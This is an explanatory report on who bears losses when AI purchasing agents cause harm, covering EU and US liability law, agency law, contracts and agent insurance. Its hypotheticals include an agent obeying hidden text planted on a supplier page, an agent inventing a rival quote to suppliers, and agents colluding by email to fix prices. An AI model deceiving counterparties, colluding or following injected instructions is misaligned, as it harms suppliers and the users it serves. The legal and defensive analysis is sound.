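An injured person can claim the full amount from any of the liable companies, which can then divide the cost among themselves. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, but a provider that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

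Under the European Union's product liability directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Suppose a family's agent orders a scooter battery with the wrong voltage, and the battery sets fire to their house. If a court finds the agent defective, the family can claim for injuries, damage to the house and resulting costs such as a hotel stay. The provider can't reduce its liability to the family by blaming a seller that exploited a security flaw in the agent, and it can't exclude that liability in its contract terms. It also can't use the agent's unexpected behaviour as a defence. According to the directive's preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm.

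### How the directive helps with proof

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order has to be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the provider to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

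The court presumes a defect if the provider doesn't disclose relevant evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An agent without legally required logging would break such a rule. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

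When a case is too complex to prove in the usual way, a further presumption lets the family show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble's examples of such cases include a claim that would otherwise require the claimant to explain how an AI system works internally.

The provider can try to rebut all these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. The defence would be weak against a claim about prompt injection, because developers have known about the problem for years.

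### Would the directive ever cover a bad purchase?

The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer overpays $6,700 for blades | No | The claimant is a company and has only lost money |
| A self-employed toolmaker overpays for blades | No | The toolmaker has only lost money |
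| A family pays $1,800 to a fake hotel | No | The family has only lost money |
| The wrong blade shatters and injures a machine operator | Yes, if the agent was defective | Personal injury |
| The same blade wrecks the cutting machine | No | Property used only for business |
| It hits a toolmaker's van, used for work and family trips | Yes, if the agent was defective | Property used partly for private purposes |
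| The agent deletes a family's only copy of its photos | Yes, if the agent was defective | Loss of data not used for work |

A payment moves money to someone else without destroying it, so the family's loss of $1,800 to the fake hotel isn't destruction of property, even if money counts as property. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss also shouldn't trigger liability by itself. An agent that overpays is unfit for its job rather than unsafe, so it may not be defective in the directive's sense. The manufacturer's claim would therefore fail even if the directive covered companies.

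The directive covers money lost because of an injury, such as the operator's wages, but not the manufacturer's lost production while the machine is out of use. The manufacturer can still sue under its contract or national negligence law, because the directive doesn't affect those claims.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left open

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Businesses as well as consumers could have claimed under it for any loss that national law compensates, including pure economic loss in some countries. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because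 it expected no agreement.

The manufacturer would have gained little from the directive. An ordinary purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so the disclosure rule wouldn't have applied. The presumption would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the manufacturer would still have had to show carelessness. Without the directive, fault-based claims depend on national law in each of the 27 member states.

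Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), one of them, Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that build and supply AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by late October the centrist groups were divided over bringing the rules back. The Product Liability Directive already covers the example one Green member gave, an exploding phone charger, but it does not cover software that empties an account without damaging anything.

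### California removes one defence

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the manufacturer's agent invents a rival quote and a supplier sues, the manufacturer, the provider and the developer can't defend themselves by saying that the agent made up the quote on its own.

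The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but the supplier still has to prove its case. Defendants can also still dispute causation or argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear which defences remain. The foreseeability defence is unconvincing for a false quote, since models have repeatedly lied to suppliers in simulations, but it might work for stranger behaviour.

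Congress is considering broader liability. Transformer reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could help a supplier that gave a discount because of an invented quote. The manufacturer with the forty orders would probably not count as a third party, because it chose the agent.

Other proposals have similar limits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Because that bill addresses hacking, it wouldn't cover a purchase of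 overpriced blades.

The Trump administration favours using liability to enforce AI safety, which leaves open who would pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules, but experts warn that existing US law may not cover agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). If the people companies harm can't win in court, relying on lawsuits gives those companies little reason to be careful. Senator Hawley wants new regulation, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

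US courts haven't settled when developers and deployers are liable for harm an agent causes. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as the customer's tool, which suggests considering the customer's liability first. But the case was about access to Amazon's computers, not compensation for a bad purchase.

### Can agency law govern something that isn't a legal agent?

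An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer itself was careful. If a manufacturer's buyer carelessly orders dangerous blades and they injure a visitor, the visitor can use this rule against the manufacturer. When an AI agent places the order, there may be no careless employee, so the manufacturer could reduce its liability by replacing the buyer with an agent.

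In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2025) looks for a way to close such gaps. He accepts that software isn't legally an agent but uses the law on human agents as an "analytic lens". An AI agent raises many of the same problems as a human one. It may have information its user lacks, exceed its authority, serve someone else's interests or pass work to others.

The usual remedies don't transfer as easily to AI agents. A company can offer a human buyer a bonus for low prices, check the buyer's work, and dismiss or sue a dishonest buyer. Bonuses and lawsuits don't motivate software, and it may work too fast for people to check. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that programming it to pursue its own financial gain would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often make mistakes because they lack competence, which a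 penalty wouldn't fix.

This is a strong objection to placing legal duties on the software itself. Kolt would instead place liability on the people and companies that design, operate and use it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, someone who uses a human agent is liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for AI, under which the developer would be responsible for careless training, the provider for careless design, and the manufacturer for choosing an untested agent or reviewing its orders too rarely.

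A liability rule shouldn't depend only on how much control each company had, because a company could then escape liability by not controlling its agent, as Oliver points out. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. The first question gives companies a reason to act on what they know. The second helps victims get paid, but on its own it could make a rich developer pay for a deployer's carelessness.

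Kolt is less sure about two other rules of agency law. One limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may excuse too much harm when agents are unpredictable. The other requires more care from specialists. If courts demanded more of a specialised purchasing agent than of a general one, large developers might stop making specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies with less money for safety. The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI could instead encourage developers to make specialised agents, because the guidelines are stricter about general ones.

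Other researchers also prefer to borrow ideas from agency law without applying it directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using agency law principles in training, so that a model learns to act loyally without needing to fear punishment. That partly answers the objection about deterrence, but someone still has to pay for the harm when the training fails. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that these approaches rely heavily on common law and leave out other legal systems, so they are less useful to a manufacturer in France or Germany.

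### Who answers when agents fix prices?

Kolt identifies collusion between agents as a problem for policymakers but doesn't settle who should be liable. Suppose five manufacturers each buy 480 sets of blades a year at $833 a set. Without being told to, their agents email one another and agree to pay no more than $783. The suppliers lose $50 on each set, or $120,000 a year.

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on the prices they pay, as well as the prices they charge. In 1948, the Supreme Court applied this rule to sugar refiners that had fixed what they paid farmers for beets. Contract law treats messages from a company's agent as the company's own, and a court could well do the same here, even if the manufacturers argued that no human had agreed to anything. AB 316 would also stop them from blaming the agents' autonomy in a California lawsuit. A criminal conviction is less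 likely, since prosecutors would normally have to prove that a person intended to join the agreement.

US law triples the civil damages in cartel cases and allows the suppliers to claim the whole amount from any member. One manufacturer could therefore owe up to $360,000 for a scheme that saved it $24,000 and that nobody at the company knew about.

EU law would probably also hold the manufacturers responsible. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee working under a company's control. The company therefore can't avoid liability by saying that an algorithm set its prices.

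The legal outcome changes if the agents never communicate and each learns separately that refusing to pay more than $783 eventually brings prices down. US and EU law generally allow companies to adapt independently to what their competitors do, so the suppliers could lose the same $120,000 and have no one to sue.

If all five manufacturers use the same agent, the agent's provider could also be liable. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped run cartels in products it didn't sell. But AC-Treuhand knew about the cartels, while a provider might never read its agents' emails. If providers were liable only when they knew about a cartel, they would have a reason not to look for one. Under Kolt's proposal, they would have a reason to check, because they could be liable for failing to supervise the agents.

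## How should losses be divided and insured?

Under current law, the manufacturer will probably have to absorb the $6,700 it overpaid unless it can recover the money from the supplier or has a good contract with its provider. Economists who study accident law would ask whether that result helps prevent future losses. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent such losses at the lowest cost. That party bears the loss even if it did nothing wrong, so that it has a reason to prevent future losses whenever prevention costs less than paying for them.

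Judge Learned Hand's test from the barge case uses similar figures to decide who was careless. Written as a formula, it requires a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Few precautions work perfectly, so B should really be compared with the amount by which the precaution reduces P × L. The Hand formula can find several parties careless for the same loss, or none, while Calabresi's test looks for the one best placed to act.

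### Who could have stopped the rigged page most cheaply?

In the earlier example, 1,000 manufacturers share an agent. Each has a 2% yearly risk from a rigged page, and their expected losses total $134,000. Suppose the rigged pages are on a marketplace website (the catalogue host) and the dishonest suppliers have vanished. The costs below are illustrative.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net saving |
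|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Each manufacturer checks the average of ten prices | $12,000 | $100,000 | $88,000 |
| Provider | Builds the same check into every customer's agent | $32,000 | $100,000 | $68,000 |
| Provider | Filters out hidden text | $30,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Catalogue host | Scans every page for text that people can't see | $60,000 | $107,000 | $47,000 |
| Payment provider | Collects order details and compares prices | $150,000 | $67,000 | −$83,000 |

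The users can avoid the losses at the lowest cost. Under the Hand formula, the users, the provider and the host would each be careless if they did nothing, but the payment provider would not. But the precautions overlap. Once the price check is running, expected losses fall to $34,000. The filter would cost $30,000 and prevent only about $11,000 of that, so a provider that supplies the check isn't careless for leaving out the filter.

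The host scans the same pages however many buyers read them, so it would become the cheapest avoider if there were more than about 3,100 manufacturers.

The answer also changes if users lack information. If only one manufacturer in ten has heard of prompt injection and sets up the check, making users bear the loss saves just $8,800 a year. The provider knows about the weakness and can switch the check on for everyone, so the loss should fall on the provider. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test in 1972 to allow for this, placing the loss on whoever is best placed to compare the costs and act on the result.

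A contract can undo that choice. Suppose the provider's terms cap its liability at $1,200 per customer. With 20 losses a year, it pays $24,000. The price check would cut each loss from $6,700 to $1,700, which is still above the cap, so the provider would pay the same $24,000 and gain nothing by building the check. It could profit by selling the check to customers who understood the risk, because they would pay an extra $32 each for a precaution worth $100, but customers who don't understand the risk won't ask for it.

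There is also an objection to making one party bear every loss. Darapaneni and colleagues draw on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party with nothing at stake will invest too little in preventing it. They point out that the person who approves an agent's last step is often exposed to liability, while the designer of the retrieval software that caused the error isn't. If the provider bore every loss, the manufacturer's buyer would have little reason to respond to the alarms.

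### Rival proposals

Several large US banks want the user to bear the loss, and payment law already tends to assign it that way. Bearing the loss gives users a reason to set limits and write clear instructions. But users know the least about an agent's weaknesses, and *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (Ashfords, 2026) warns that people won't trust agents if users bear the risk of every technically permitted payment.

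A New York enforcement attorney took the opposite view at a banking conference in November, arguing that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Such a rule would give providers a strong reason to enforce spending limits outside the model.

A rule for dividing losses would have to define the loss. Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) discussed an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. If it buys the product, the provider might owe £2 or the whole £202. Disputes over a less exact instruction, such as "close to the beach", would take longer to resolve.

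Courts could instead divide the loss by fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers a user who asks an agent to arrange meetings and speaking slots at Davos. The agent negotiates and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. A court would examine the instruction, the messages and any warnings, and ask whether the user had a real chance to check the commitment before the agent made it. Companies that let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step could be liable. A user who knowingly gave it blanket authority might bear part of the loss.

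Dividing a $6,700 loss by fault seems fair, but the expert evidence could easily cost more than the loss. Someone also has to take on any fault assigned to the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested how mock jurors divide fault in such cases. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors assigned 40% of the fault to the deployer, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer is responsible for its AI system, the deployer's share rises to 55%. If the 15% is instead divided among all three parties in proportion to their shares, the victim's share rises to about 12% and the victim receives less compensation.

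Under strict liability, the provider pays even if nobody proves carelessness, and compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to compensate the victim. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a system in which every agent must carry insurance, at a price that depends on its reputation, certificates and record. The insurer pays the victim, then tries to recover the money from whoever was liable. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests requiring insurance or a bond only from high-risk providers.

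Justice Roger Traynor made the main argument for strict liability in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), reasoning that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Spreading the manufacturers' losses would add $134 a year to the price of each agent. Careful customers would then subsidise careless ones, unless the policy made each customer bear part of its own loss. Compulsory insurance would also effectively ban any agent that no insurer would cover.

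| Rule | A family's agent spends $6,200 on a $5,000 budget | The forty overpriced orders |
|---|---|---|
| The user bears the loss | The family pays the extra $1,200 | The manufacturer loses $6,700 |
| The provider pays if the agent exceeds its instructions | The provider owes $1,200 | The manufacturer probably loses $6,700, because every order was within its limit |
| Each party pays according to its fault | Depends largely on whether the provider offered a working spending cap | Probably shared, because the agent obeyed hidden text and the manufacturer reviewed its orders only monthly |
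| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The provider's insurer pays $1,200 | The provider's insurer pays $6,700, if the rule covers purely financial losses |

A fixed split would avoid arguments over fault. When a UK fraud victim gets a refund for a bank transfer, the sending and receiving payment firms each pay half, up to a cap of £85,000, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) explains. For an £800 refund, each firm pays £400, and neither has to prove that the other was careless. But the agent's provider pays nothing under this scheme. Some participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable feared that regulators would put the burden on financial firms because those are the only companies they can reach. According to Ashfords, the UK government asked in July 2026 whether its liability rules need to change for agent payments.

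### What the payments industry proposes

In May 2026, the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES) published a white paper, *Agentic Payments: An Industry Approach to Liability and Authority*. The paper takes three ideas from the law on human agents: verifying that the agent acts for the customer, establishing what the customer authorised, and setting out who is responsible when something goes wrong. It concludes that existing payments law is largely workable and that industry should help fill the gaps.

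The organisations behind the paper have an interest in that conclusion. CFES represents banks, financial technology firms and other companies. It developed the paper with FS Vector, a consultancy that advises such companies and is a major sponsor of CFES. Meta, whose Muse agent now places about half of the agent orders in Forter's data, joined CFES to present the paper at a webinar in June. Meta would benefit from rules that hold users responsible for their agents' mistakes. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* (2026) advertised the webinar partly as a way to get ahead of "fragmented or rigid regulatory intervention". CFES's announcement mentions a discussion with banks, payment companies and others in the industry, but no consumer groups.

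The conclusion is reasonable for a stolen login, which payment law already covers, but weaker for a purchase that is within the budget and still not what the user wanted. Wagman says no rule currently determines who pays for such a purchase, and doubts that private standards will settle the question, because every company involved would prefer the loss to fall on another.

In April, American Express announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered and must send American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. The protection is still only planned, and its value will depend on its terms. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, adds that it doesn't settle what losses merchants must absorb. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that wants merchants to bear less of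 the risk.

### What happened when card companies shifted liability

Until October 2015, the bank that issued a US card usually bore the loss when a thief copied its magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side hadn't adopted chips, which are much harder to copy. The shop's side paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had.

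The rule worked well against counterfeit cards. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. But criminals moved online, where a chip in the card doesn't help. Federal Reserve figures show in-person card fraud falling from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping grew by only about 15% that year, so that growth doesn't explain most of the increase.

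Wagman cites the chip rule as an example of deciding in advance who bears a loss. A version for agents might place the loss on whichever company didn't support signed mandates. Suresh reports that no such rule exists yet, although EMVCo, which maintains the chip specifications, has set up a task force on agent payments.

An agent rule would be harder to design. It's much harder to check whether an agent used good judgement than whether a shop had a chip reader. The chip also prevented the fraud, while a signed mandate whose only limit was $1,000 would have allowed all forty orders. And if the rule covered only card payments, fraudsters could steer agents towards bank transfers or stablecoins.

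### What contracts do now

Until lawmakers or card networks choose a rule, contracts determine who bears many of these losses, usually in the provider's favour. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, observe that providers often disclaim consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost production.

Many terms also cap the total a customer can recover. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the manufacturer paid $100 a month for its agent under a similar cap, it could recover at most $1,200 of its $6,700 loss.

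An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot tools. That promise wouldn't help a customer whose agent overpaid. OpenAI's 2024 terms instead required business users to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. Under a term like that, if the manufacturer's agent invented a rival quote and the supplier sued the provider, the manufacturer might have to pay.

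According to Ashfords, the AI company, the wallet provider, the bank and the merchant may each claim to be only a technical intermediary with a limited role, so each contract places responsibility on someone else. A small manufacturer can't renegotiate all of these contracts, but it can compare providers. A useful liability cap would be at least as high as the amount the agent can spend between reviews, which is $10,000 in the staged design.

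### Can a business insure its agent?

Insurance for agents exists, but the market is young. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent" in March 2026. This means that older policies on cyberattacks or professional mistakes may cover an agent's errors without mentioning AI, even though the insurers haven't charged for the risk.

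Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026, standard wording has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims by other people. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions.

A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI, as an addition to an existing policy or as a separate one. The separate policies cover failures such as invented facts, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call these products expensive, scarce and often narrow.

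One clause a manufacturer should check is an exclusion for failures of the underlying model, which Trout and colleagues recommend because a single faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers. After the forty orders, the insurer could blame the model for obeying the hidden text, and the manufacturer could blame the provider's software for letting the text in, but neither could prove its case without good logs.

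The other clause defines what counts as one loss. Suppose the manufacturer bears the first $1,000 of each loss. The insurer then pays $5,700 if the forty orders count as one loss, but nothing if they count as forty losses of $167 each.

Certification can help a company get cover. Trout and colleagues compare four standards:

| Standard | Publisher | Focus | Does the AI have to reach a set score? |
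|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | How an organisation manages AI | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Voluntary advice on AI risks | No, and there is no certificate |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Mainly cybersecurity | No |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Security, safety and reliability of agents used by businesses | Yes, in tests repeated every quarter |

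AIUC-1 has the strictest performance requirements of the four. For example, it requires technical safeguards against invented facts and third-party tests that the agent must pass. The comparison's lead author works for the company that publishes AIUC-1, a conflict of interest that the report discloses. The comparison doesn't cover overpaying or favouring a supplier, so a manufacturer should ask whether the tests included dishonest sellers. Courts in the United States also rarely treat a certificate as decisive in a negligence case, and still weigh the costs and benefits of further precautions.

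Insurers may also ask whether an agent follows the "rule of two", which says it should have no more than two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The manufacturer's agent has all three, since it reads suppliers' pages, sees stock records and sends orders. To comply, the manufacturer could have one agent read the pages and pass only prices and part numbers to separate software that places the orders.

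### Is there enough loss data to set a price?

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but Xu and colleagues note that no histories of settled claims exist yet for AI agents. Their formula for a premium is

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

where θ covers the insurer's costs and profit, and λ is a charge for the capital it must hold against bad years. Suppose θ is 30% and λ is 5%. The manufacturer's expected loss is $134 a year, and its average loss in the worst 5% of years is $2,680, so the premium is about $308. With the average-price check, it falls to about $78. The manufacturer would save $230 a year on its premium with a check that costs $12.

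But that 2% risk is an assumption. At 0.5% the premium would be about $77, and at 8% about $1,030. A year of data on 1,000 customers would narrow the range. If 20 of them had a loss, the insurer could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 1.2% and 3.1%, so the premium would be between about $185 and $480.

This works only if the losses are independent. If a single flaw hits all 1,000 customers in one year out of fifty, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer collects $308,000 a year and owes $6.7 million in the year the flaw hits. It would learn almost nothing about that risk from several years without claims. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply over 80% of the models businesses use, so a shared flaw is a realistic danger.

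Claims data also go out of date quickly, because an update can change how an agent behaves. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest using test results to help set premiums, though the lead author's employer would benefit if insurers did so. They also want insurers to pool their claims data, as US malpractice insurers did for anaesthesia. Doctors used those data to develop safer practices and earned premium discounts of 15–25% for adopting them.

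Xu and colleagues would price insurance for each task from the customer's exposure and a log of the agent's actions. In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error was $569 with this method, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the losses, so the result depends on whether those rules are realistic. They also argue that insurers can price cover for an agent only if it has a defined role and limited permissions. They could cover an agent that only reorders blades, for example, but not one that does any office task.

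An insurer could therefore set a rough price today for covering one manufacturer's ordinary purchasing mistakes. It has much less basis for pricing the risk of a flaw that affects every customer at once, and would probably exclude that loss or cap the payout.
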